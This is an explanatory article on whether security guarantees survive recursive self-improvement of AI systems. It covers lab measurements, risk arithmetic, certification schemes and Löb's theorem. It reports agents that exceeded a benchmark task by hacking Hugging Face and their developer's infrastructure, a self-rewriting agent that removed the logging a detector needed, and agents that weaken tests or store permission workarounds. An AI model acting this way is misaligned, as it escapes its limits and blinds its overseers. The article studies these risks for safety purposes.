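# Security guarantees during recursive self-improvement of AI systems and how they could fail

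## What are recursive self-improvement and a security guarantee?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. The improvements extend to the development process itself, including how faults are found, how a replacement system is trained, and who or what decides that it is good enough. For a long time, RSI was studied mostly by theorists. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, published measurements of how much of their own research is now done by AI systems.

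A security guarantee is a claim, backed by proof, tests or procedure, that a system keeps a stated property under stated assumptions and threats. For example, a developer might claim that outsiders cannot copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and let anyone who has them run it. Such a claim is about a particular system. RSI keeps replacing that system, and each time the claim may no longer hold.

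### What counts as recursive

A recursive function takes its own output as its next input. Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, gave an example in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* A person's ancestors can be listed by finding the parents, then the parents' parents, and so on. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), people ask a current AI to create a better one, then ask the new one to do the same. Zittrain added that each new AI may also be asked to refine the definition of "better", in which case the AIs a few generations later could be quite different from the first.

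Companies disagree about how much of the work AI must do to count as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Mint reported that some count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others reserve the term for AI that does the job fully autonomously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses the strict definition, a system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says Anthropic had not reached it. Under the loose definition, RSI is years old, since programmers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

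Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, define RSI by what changes rather than by how little people do. They divide a learning system into three components. The policy *h* is whatever carries out tasks: a model, together with its prompts, memory and tools. The inductive bias *B* is the set of choices that govern how the policy learns, such as which data to train on and what objective to train for. The update function *U* is the procedure that revises those choices. One round of improvement, numbered *t*, then looks like this:

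hₜ₊₁ = A(hₜ, Eₜ₊₁), with the learning process A running under Bₜ

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

*E* is new experience, and *F* is feedback on performance and on earlier attempts at improvement. The first line describes ordinary learning. In the second, *U* appears on both sides because the procedure produces its own replacement, which then runs the next round. This self-replacement distinguishes RSI from related methods. Conventional machine learning changes only *h*. AutoML, software that searches for a good learning algorithm, also changes *B* but keeps the search rule its designers gave it.

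This definition allows for human approval in the process. It is the more useful definition for security because a guarantee can fail well before humans stop being involved.

### One round, and three kinds of change

Pu and colleagues break each round into four steps and illustrate them with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with some independence. The agent in their example habitually submits untested patches.

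1. **Diagnosis.** The agent goes through records of its past work and identifies the habit.
2. **Proposal.** It drafts a change, in this case a standing instruction to run tests before every submission.
3. **Testing.** It tries the change on coding tasks held back for the purpose, looking for losses on other tasks as well as gains. The decision that ends this step is the approval check.
4. **Adoption.** The accepted change becomes part of the successor, a later version that inherits something from an earlier one. Everything else stays as it was.

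The same diagnosis could have led only to a reminder to test the current patch. That would be a one-off correction, which disappears when the task ends and leaves later versions unchanged. The standing instruction is an upgrade, meaning any lasting change to a system's weights, code, instructions, memory or tools. It also changes what later rounds learn from, because an agent that tests its patches gathers different experience. Pu and colleagues describe a slightly deeper lasting change, in which the agent revises its rule for choosing training examples so that it includes more corrected cases of missed tests. This affects how later policies learn, but the procedure for writing such rules stays the same.

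The agent can also change that procedure, which alters the improvement mechanism, the part of the process that proposes, tests and accepts upgrades. In the example, the old procedure counted failures and adjusted the selection rule directly. The new one searches over several candidate rules. To evaluate the new procedure, the agent has to run whole trial rounds and judge the resulting policies, under the same external criteria and the same total budget. If the new procedure passes, the agent uses it to write the selection rules from then on.

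A single upgrade can be tested by examining the new version, but testing a changed mechanism requires judging upgrades that nobody has proposed yet. Pu and colleagues keep their example simple by holding the acceptance criteria fixed. In a real system, a change to the mechanism could also affect the validation steps and access controls, and they argue that existing protections would then need reassessment.

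### The four parts of a guarantee

A usable security guarantee names a property, the system version it covers, the assumptions about threats and environment, and the evidence. Without these details, a claim such as "our research environment is secure" is too vague to check. For example, a developer might claim that AI agents cannot connect to outside machines from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software. The property is the absence of unapproved connections, and the version is the specific model, tools, and sandbox build. The developer might assume that no employee helps the agents and that the agents cannot find an unknown flaw in the sandbox software. The evidence might be a month of failed attempts to break out. If the developer then switches to a model that is better at hacking, the stated property stays the same, but the assumption that the agents cannot find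 an unknown flaw may no longer be true.

Published risk claims have the same parts, and outside reviewers have found fault with two of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the claims cover Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and so do not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. METR (2026) criticized the evidence more strongly, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey whose sample size, framing and coarse questions made it a poor guide to the overall level of risk.

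Anthropic's next report, in August, covered the models it had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, after Anthropic had finished training newer internal models.

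Evidence for a guarantee can be a proof. The standard example is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2006. Pu and colleagues summarise it as a machine that may rewrite any of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved the rewrite useful under its current utility function and axioms. If these don't include resistance to theft, the machine can still accept a rewrite that makes theft easier.

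Testing offers less certainty but works on real systems. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to the company's code for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. Anthropic estimated that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Claude models also write most of the code, so the reviewer may share their blind spots.

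A guarantee by procedure rests on steps that people and machines must follow every time. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any moment in August 2026, and that a monitor checked every action they took before it was executed. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system examined activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. The guarantee depends on the monitor's ability to recognise harmful actions. The low blocking rate does not establish that ability, because it could mean either that the agents rarely attempted harmful actions or that the monitor missed them.

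### Security and alignment

Pu and colleagues follow existing standards in defining security as the protection of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and information against unauthorised access or interference. For an AI developer, this means resisting theft, tampering and misuse. Alignment concerns whether the system pursues the intended goals. A system can have either property without the other, as when a well-behaved model runs on an unprotected server and is aligned but insecure.

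OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, divides alignment into goal alignment and value alignment (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). Goal alignment is about whether a system attempts the task it was given. Value alignment is about how it behaves when instructions are unclear, conflict or don't cover the situation.

In July 2026 an alignment failure led to a security breach. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that required them to exploit software vulnerabilities to retrieve hidden answers. Some of the tasks had no known solution, but the agents kept trying and in some cases searched for solutions online. Kumari reports that they kept to a limit against manipulating people but did not apply the same restraint to other actions outside their tasks. They eventually hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.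 They had also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

The intruders in this case were the developer's own agents, working on an assigned task. A guarantee whose threat assumptions listed only outside hackers and disloyal staff would not have covered them. Poor security can also cause unintended behaviour, because an attacker who tampers with an agent's memory can redirect what the agent does next.

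### How far the process has gone

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

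Code is only part of research. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. On the first measure, Raj reports, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the fifth of six levels on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, meaning the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at that level or the one below, where AI does large chunks under close direction. None had reached the top level. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes that level as one where a system would identify a problem, work out what to do, build and test a solution, and deploy it with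 no human involvement.

Anthropic's 26% figure is a rough estimate derived from internal records such as Slack messages. No standard method exists for this kind of measurement, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company itself warned about using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That figure counts the time agents spent running, regardless of what they achieved. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's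 next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In a newer assessment, METR measured results instead of activity, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, which suggests that little of the speed-up people feel carries through to the finished model.

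Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster. McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said it is hard to say exactly how much.

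People still decide the direction of the research. At OpenAI, they choose the research goals and which findings to follow up, and they still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic similarly says that its researchers decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

This share also seems to be shrinking, though the evidence is thinner. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, judged the suggestions. It preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. The sample is biased towards the models because it consists of human mistakes. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the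 judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The approval check relies partly on human review. Agents now produce code faster than Anthropic's staff can read it, and the company says this review has become a bottleneck.

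## Why might a guarantee for one version not hold for the next?

A guarantee is a conditional statement of the form "if these assumptions hold, the system has this property", and the evidence supports the whole statement, not the property alone. When an upgrade undermines a guarantee, it usually does so by making one of the assumptions false, and rarely by refuting the statement itself. The statement is then still true but no longer applies to the system in use. The upgraded system may well still have the property, but the developer has no grounds for claiming so until someone checks again.

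Mathematical guarantees can also fail to carry over from one version to the next. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers the standard learning-theory result that a learner given enough examples comes close to the best performance its class of models allows, whatever the source of the data. This result still holds after self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity (roughly, how complicated a pattern a model can fit) of every model the agent could turn itself into. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that can keep increasing its capacity without limit, even if every upgrade so far has raised its score.

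### One agent, four broken conditions

A coding agent might need permission for each protected action, such as changing a file on a live server. The guarantee is that it never takes such an action without permission, and the original program keeps this guarantee by checking before every action. The example follows an experiment in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which language models repeatedly edited such programs to make them cheaper to run.

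Suppose an edit to the system itself makes the agent store the result of its permission check and repeat the check only when the version number on its access token changes. The new program passes every test that the old one passed, with less computation. But the guarantee now holds only if the version number changes whenever someone withdraws permission, an assumption the original program did not need.

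That assumption fails when the environment changes. The service introduces delegated permission, so the agent's right to act depends on another user's. If that user loses access, the agent's token keeps its old version number and the agent continues to act, even though its code hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues introduced new kinds of permission after four generations of fully tested edits. They found that 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol were then unsafe. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to miss work they were allowed to do, while those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. All the unedited originals also stayed correct, because they still checked permissions every time. Widening an agent's permissions can have the same effect as changing the service, since a flaw that is harmless in an agent with read-only access may do a lot of harm in one that can delete files.

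Once the operators know about delegation, they add tests for it, so passes recorded earlier cover less than new ones. A self-improving system often keeps an archive of earlier versions with their scores. If it keeps selecting versions by those recorded scores, the program with the stored permission still ranks near the top. Selecting this way kept an unsafe program in 22 of 48 editing histories, although the archive contained a correct alternative in all 22. Rerunning the current tests and updating the scores reduced that number to zero, but three of the 48 still failed separately written tests, so the expanded suite also had gaps. The agent can also weaken the suite, for example by dropping a slow permission test, and later versions then pass a weaker suite under the same name.

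Finally, the improvement mechanism can change. Suppose an agent is meant to restore the original program when every candidate fails, but it revises this rule to leave the current program running and avoid interruptions. The tests would still detect a flaw, but the flawed program would keep running. Zhang and colleagues compared these two rules using the same failed programs, proposed repairs and test results. In the 14 cases where the current program and both proposals failed, restoring the original always made the system safe and keeping the current program never did. The researchers set both rules by hand, so the experiment shows the effect of such a revision but not that an agent would choose it.

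The same problem arises with robots. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that an updated controller may violate the assumptions of a safety guard built for the previous version. A revised reset routine may also no longer return the robot to a safe starting position.

### Three levels of claim

The program with the stored permission passed its tests honestly. The mistake would be to read that pass as a claim about later versions. Pu and colleagues separate three levels of claim, which need different evidence:

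| Level | Claim about the coding agent | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single update | Storing the permission answer causes no unauthorised actions | A comparison of the program before and after, under declared tests |
| Successor | Later versions built on this code cause none either | Signs that they inherited and actually use the change, then the same checks on the resulting system |
| Revised mechanism | The new rule for accepting upgrades still yields safe versions | A record that the rule changed and went back into use, then checks on the upgrades it produced |

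Testing only the first and last versions in a series of successors can miss a failure in between. Pu and colleagues count the whole sequence as a failure if an intermediate version discloses secrets, even when the first and last versions pass. The checks also have to cover the memories and skills derived from a change, and any old versions that remain accessible.

To show that a revised mechanism is better than the old one, and not merely that it still works, a developer needs a controlled comparison in which both start from the same system and have the same budget. Such comparisons are rare. Pu and colleagues cite a review of 26 studies that claimed to improve an improvement procedure, of which only four matched the starting material and the budget. The studies that put a revised mechanism back into use have also mostly measured capability, with much less evidence on whether safety constraints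 held over the same sequence of versions. Claims about mechanisms are therefore currently the hardest to support.

### How small risks add up

If each upgrade has a 1% chance of losing the guarantee, independently of the others, the chance that the guarantee still holds after *n* upgrades is 0.99ⁿ. This falls to about one half after 69 upgrades and to 37% after 100. For a 95% chance that it still holds after 100 upgrades, the risk *p* per upgrade must satisfy (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.95, so *p* is about 0.05%, or one loss in roughly 2,000 upgrades.

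If each upgrade independently carries the same risk *p* of breaking the guarantee, the chance that the guarantee holds through *n* upgrades is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as *n* grows, however small *p* is. The risk therefore has to shrink as the upgrades continue. Scrivens (2026) states in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that the chance of never accepting an unsafe change stays above zero only if the risks of all the steps have a finite sum. For example, a developer could allow a 2.5% risk for the first upgrade, 1.25% for the second, and half as much each time after that. The total never exceeds 5%, so the guarantee holds through every upgrade with a probability of at least 95%. This bound holds even when the upgrades are not independent, because the chance that at least one of them breaks the guarantee is never greater than the sum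 of their separate risks.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar budget into an approval check. If the underlying tests are valid, the chance of ever accepting an upgrade that is not an improvement stays below a level the user sets. As with the Gödel machine, this guarantee covers security only if the objective being improved includes it.

The drawback is that the approval check must keep getting stricter, so it also rejects more good upgrades. Scrivens calculates how severe this can be for a check that sorts upgrades by an imperfect signal. Suppose safe and unsafe upgrades differ by one standard deviation on that signal, and the developer tolerates one expected mistake in a million steps. The check could then accept at most about 87 good upgrades. This particular limit does not apply to a check that requires proof, provided it can find the proofs.

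*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) also finds strict control over all rounds too conservative. It proposes a measure modelled on the false discovery rate, which statisticians use to limit the expected share of errors among accepted results. Tolerating a small share of bad upgrades makes more sense when each one slightly reduces performance than when a single failure can destroy the property being protected.

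### Adding repair

So far the arithmetic has assumed that a lost guarantee stays lost. Suppose instead that it fails with a probability of 1% in any round when it holds, and that developers restore it with a probability of 20% in any round when it does not. If *a*ₜ is the chance that it holds in round *t*, then

*a*ₜ₊₁ = 0.99 *a*ₜ + 0.20 (1 − *a*ₜ)

If a guarantee has a 1% chance of failing in each round of self-improvement, and a failed guarantee has a 20% chance of being restored in each round, the probability that it holds settles at 0.20 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 95%. On average, the guarantee lasts 100 rounds and then takes five to restore.

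That 95% is a share of time, and the chance of at least one lapse in the first 100 rounds is still 63%. Whether lapses matter depends on the property. It may be tolerable for an agent to be too ready to edit files for a few rounds if someone can undo the edits, but it is not tolerable for outsiders to be able to copy the model weights for a few rounds, because fixing the server does not retrieve any copy they made.

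The calculation also assumes that a flaw that breaks the guarantee never disables whatever would find or fix it. If one such flaw in ten does, the chance that the guarantee holds drops to 87% after 100 rounds and 37% after 1,000, and eventually to zero. Pu and colleagues describe a flaw of this kind in an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own coding agent. One candidate removed the logging that a hidden detector needed, without correcting the behaviour the detector was meant to find.

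This can also happen without tampering. In the 22 histories where old scores kept an unsafe program in place, a repair was already in the archive, but the system had not selected it by the hundredth round of editing. The 20% in the calculation therefore depends on the improvement mechanism, which may itself be changing, so it is not a fixed property of the flaws.

### Why independence is doubtful

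Successors inherit code, memories and skills, so a flaw in one version is likely to be present in the next. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that both find a way around a permission check. One produces an unsafe response and retains nothing, while the other stores the workaround as a reusable skill and earns a high score with it. Later workflows call the skill, and a model trained on those workflows may learn the same shortcut.

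A single event can also break many versions at once. In the delegation experiment, failures depended on which model edited the program: 22 of GPT's 24 programs were unsafe, and none of Qwen's were. Independent failures would not cluster like that. Failures also cluster when the models that write code and the models that review it share blind spots.

Dependence between upgrades can also make a guarantee more likely to survive. Imagine 100 developers, one of whom loses the guarantee at every upgrade while the other 99 never lose it. The average risk per upgrade is still 1%, but each developer's own risk is either 0% or 100%. For the same reason, 100 successive versions from one developer are much weaker evidence about the average risk than 100 versions from unrelated developers.

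### What a clean test record shows

A developer who wants to rely on a risk of 0.05% needs evidence that it is not really 1%. If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate if none of the *n* tests fails. After 300 tests without a failure, the bound is still about 1%.

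The same rule applies to upgrades. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.05% of upgrades lose the guarantee, a developer would need about 6,000 independent upgrades without a loss, and a reliable way to detect any loss. Many tests on a single version measure only how often that version fails, so they can't show how often the upgrade process produces a bad version.

The bound also holds only for cases like those tested. A more capable successor may try different actions, as in the sandbox example, and reach situations the earlier model never did. None of the original suites in the delegation experiment included delegated permission, so running them a thousand more times would not have exposed the flaw.

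Test suites often miss changes in behaviour even when the environment stays the same. Pu and colleagues found that the project's own tests for mini-swe-agent, a small coding agent, rejected 25.3% of the revisions that altered its behaviour. A suite built with an automated search for better tests rejected 59.9%. Tests can also become less reliable with reuse, because each accept-or-reject decision gives the improvement mechanism a little information about the test, and over many rounds the mechanism can end up fitting its proposals to the test.

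### The case that upgrades help

Developers also use upgrades to fix flaws. In the delegation experiment, ordinary editing repaired the unsafe programs within one generation once the new tests had exposed them. In the main part of the study, testing every candidate in full led to fully correct programs that cost over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of the tests. Pu and colleagues describe another system that had picked up an insecure instruction. Further rounds of improvement removed the instruction once the benchmark penalised the vulnerability.

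Refusing to upgrade isn't safe either. The original program happened to remain correct when delegated permission was introduced, but Zhang and colleagues also tested a rule change that made every stored version wrong. The only protection then was to pause the agent until an edit produced a correct version. Attackers also learn new methods, so a product that never changes becomes easier to break into.

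The objection is right that an upgrade does not make a system less secure by default, and that a developer who repairs quickly can do better than one who freezes a system. It is a weaker argument for relaxing checks, because in both examples of successful repair, someone had first written a test for the specific flaw. In the second example, the clean benchmark did not test for the flaw, and the instruction stayed in place. There is still limited evidence on whether repairs last through several successors.

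### How other fields re-certify changed products

Other fields already certify products that keep changing. The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, include "assurance continuity" rules on when a certificate can cover a changed version. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) provides for maintenance, re-evaluation and re-assessment. Sweden's scheme now follows a newer edition from February 2024, according to CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025).

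Maintenance is for minor changes. The developer analyses their impact, and if the certifying authority agrees that they do not weaken the assurance, the existing certificate covers the new version. Maintenance is generally possible for up to two years after certification. A major change requires re-evaluation, in which an independent evaluator examines the product and the authority issues a new certificate. Maintenance does not cover new attacks. Re-assessment is for a product that has stayed the same while attacks have improved.

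The size of a change does not determine which route applies. CCDB notes that a widespread change may not affect the assurance, while a change to a small part of the product may have far-reaching effects. Bug fixes have unpredictable effects and can count as minor or major. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one, so IPA, which runs Japan's scheme, asks developers who have used maintenance repeatedly to check the total change since the originally certified product, not only the latest change. The rules also cover the development environment, including the procedures for building, delivering and fixing the product. When a developer changes security measures there, an independent facility re-examines the affected measures.

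The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some changes to medical devices in advance. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of an AI-enabled device can submit the device with a plan that describes the intended modifications, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those modifications without a new submission for each. If a change is not in the plan, or misses the plan's performance criteria, the maker has to decide whether it needs a new submission, and it usually does.

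The plan is much harder to change than the device. FDA staff said in a January 2025 webinar that modifying an authorised plan will generally require a new review. If another product later seeks clearance by comparison with the device, the comparison uses the version the agency reviewed, before any changes made under the plan. Like the Japanese rule, this prevents a series of small changes from moving the point of reference.

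Recursive self-improvement fits these schemes badly. A change plan lists modifications in advance, but a self-improving system is useful partly because it finds modifications that nobody listed. Both schemes also treat changes to how the product is made, or to the change plan itself, as occasional events that call for outside review, but in recursive self-improvement such changes are routine.

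## Can a system prove that its successor is safe?

A system that could prove its upgrades safe could propose any rewrite, provided it first proved that the rewrite met a stated condition. It would not need a list of permitted modifications. A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including cases that nobody thought to put in a test suite.

### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) proposed in *Gödel Machines*, rewrites its own software only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with two programs, a problem solver that acts on the environment and a proof searcher. Its software also contains axioms describing the hardware, the environment, the starting code and the utility function, which measures expected future rewards and accounts for the resources that computation uses. The searcher generates pairs of a program that would carry out a rewrite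 and a proof about that program. The machine runs the program when the searcher finds a valid proof that running it now has higher utility than leaving the software alone.

If the machine leaves its software alone, it keeps searching, so the utility of that choice already takes into account any better rewrite it might find later. A rewrite proved to have higher utility is therefore better than waiting, which is why Schmidhuber calls it globally optimal. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the guarantee to "introspective self-improvement" by proving that such a program is equivalent to a Gödel machine. Both guarantees cover only changes that the system makes through a checked proof.

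A Gödel machine cannot adopt an improvement if it cannot prove the benefit, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take more time or memory than it has. Schmidhuber replies that people could not do much with such an improvement either. But developers routinely adopt useful changes on evidence far short of proof, and the Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on tests instead of proof.

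### Löb's theorem

It is fairly simple to prove that a rewrite makes a sorting routine faster, but harder to reason about a more capable successor, because the parent cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do. If it could, it would already be as capable. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in work summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015). They use the term Vingean reflection for reliable reasoning about future versions that may be far more intelligent than the reasoner. Such reasoning has to be abstract, in that the parent proves something about how the successor chooses its actions without knowing which actions it will choose.

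Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found an obstacle to such a proof in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor built like itself, which can approve another, as identical tiles cover a floor. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains the obstacle using a simple agent. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but not fully trusted component may suggest another action, together with a proof in some formal theory *T* that this action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and follows the suggestion only if the proof is valid. Anyone who believes the theorems of *T* can therefore believe that the agent does at least as well as its default.

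Now suppose the suggested action is to install a successor with the same design and the same theory. The parent needs to prove, in *T*, that the successor will do at least as well as its own default. The natural argument has three steps:

1. The successor's code shows that it takes an action only if that action is the default or *T* proves the action at least as good as the default.
2. If *T* proves that an action is at least as good as the default, then it is.
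3. So everything the successor does is at least as good as the default.

People who trust *T* accept the second step, but the parent has to prove it inside *T*. If φ is the claim that a certain action is at least as good as the default, and □φ means "*T* proves φ", then the second step is □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove □φ → φ only if it can already prove φ. A parent that could prove the second step for every action could therefore prove that every action, even a disastrous one, is at least as good as the default.

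The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Let *T* be a theory that includes basic arithmetic, and write □φ for "*T* proves φ". For any φ, there is a sentence *L* that *T* proves equivalent to □*L* → φ, which means "if *T* proves *L*, then φ". Suppose that *T* proves □φ → φ.

1. If *T* proves *L*, it also proves □*L* → φ, because that is what *L* amounts to. It can also verify its own proof of *L*, so it proves □*L*. Together these give φ. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □*L* → □φ.
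2. Combining this with the assumption □φ → φ, *T* proves □*L* → φ.
3. But □*L* → φ is equivalent to *L*, so *T* has proved *L*, and can therefore prove □*L*.
4. From □*L* and the second line, *T* proves φ.

If φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that *T* is consistent. A theory that proves its own consistency therefore also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

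An agent's inability to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound blocks useful rewrites, but it also prevents a mistake. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that someone or something presses a certain button at some point. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves its code unchanged. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a sound argument that a later version will. Either way the button gets pressed, so it waits. Every later version reasons identically, and the button is never pressed. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ordinary set theory escapes it because it cannot prove that its successor's arguments are sound, and so has no justification for waiting.

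### Changing the theory at each upgrade

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory than its parent's. Let *T*₀ be ordinary set theory, and let each *T*ₙ₊₁ be *T*ₙ plus the axiom that whatever *T*ₙ proves is true. A parent that uses *T*₇ can trust a successor that uses *T*₆, which can trust one that uses *T*₅. After seven upgrades the agent reaches *T*₀ and can't justify another in this way. Starting with *T*₁₀₀₀ allows more upgrades, but still a finite number, and each version can prove less than the one before.

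Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising sequence of theories, in which each theory trusts the next and upgrades can continue indefinitely. To avoid contradiction, each theory trusts the next only on statements of the form "for every time *t*, some property holds up to *t*", where a computation can check each case. Their example of such a property is that the AI does not destroy the world.

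Many security properties fit this pattern. For example, a single event at a definite time would refute the statement "At no time does the agent act without permission." The statement "The developer will eventually repair every flaw" doesn't fit, because no finite record could refute it. The restriction is therefore less limiting for security than for goals in general, though checking each case still requires a computable model of the environment.

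### Probabilistic trust

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. An agent might then consider its successor's conclusions very likely true without having to prove that they always are. This gives up certainty and does not automatically avoid the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that an early probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues was subject to the paradox in almost the same form.

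*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) introduced a later attempt, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities act as prices in a market, and the reasoner revises them as it computes. By definition, no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from a logical inductor's prices while risking only a limited loss. As a result, the reasoner comes to trust its own later beliefs. If it learns that it will later assign a statement a high probability, it tends to do so now.

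These results describe what happens in the long run. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust* that the reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything, since it hasn't yet had time to think. A long-run guarantee therefore doesn't supply the numerical limit for each upgrade that the risk budget in the previous section needs. The reasoner also has no direct beliefs about its own complete state of belief, because at any moment it has probabilities for a finite list of statements, and a full description of those probabilities is far longer than any statement on the list. An agent would need such beliefs to plan over its possible future states.

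Demski and colleagues prove results about probabilistic agents that maximise expected utility. In the simplest case, the agent uses one enormous calculation to choose its response to every possible situation. If the outcome depends only on its outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself. But this agent never has to trust a later version of itself, because it has already made every decision.

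Their most realistic theorem covers an agent that decides one action at a time and knows only the rule its later versions will follow. The theorem assumes that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one situation and does not trigger further modifications. It also assumes that the agent values its best future action at least as highly as it would if it already knew which action that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that this assumption nearly violates the Vingean principle. Even then, the theorem shows only that no self-modification looks strictly better to the agent. It does not establish what the agent does when removing a safeguard looks exactly as good as keeping it.

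### Narrower proofs and fixed checkers

Löb's theorem prevents a parent from proving that whatever its successor proves is true, but it does not rule out proofs of specific facts about that successor. Suppose all of a coding agent's network traffic has to pass through a small program that checks each address against an approved list. The parent can prove from the program's code that it lets through no connection to an unlisted address. The proof does not depend on the agent's reasoning, so it holds however clever the agent becomes, as long as no traffic can bypass the program and the list is protected from unauthorized changes.

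Such a proof establishes much less than the successor's general safety. The successor could still send a harmful message to an approved address, for example. The proof must also be redone when someone changes the filter or adds another way to reach the network. Narrow proofs avoid the Löbian obstacle because they don't require the parent to endorse everything the successor might later conclude, including its decisions about its own successors.

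Another option is to have a fixed checker outside the system verify a proof for every upgrade. The developers assume that the checker's theory is sound, so no version of the system has to prove it. Unlike a Gödel machine, the system cannot replace every part of itself, and it cannot adopt stronger axioms when the original theory is too weak to prove an upgrade safe. The checker also becomes a root of trust, the component whose correctness all other checks depend on, so the arrangement works only if the system cannot alter it.

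### What Rice's theorem rules out

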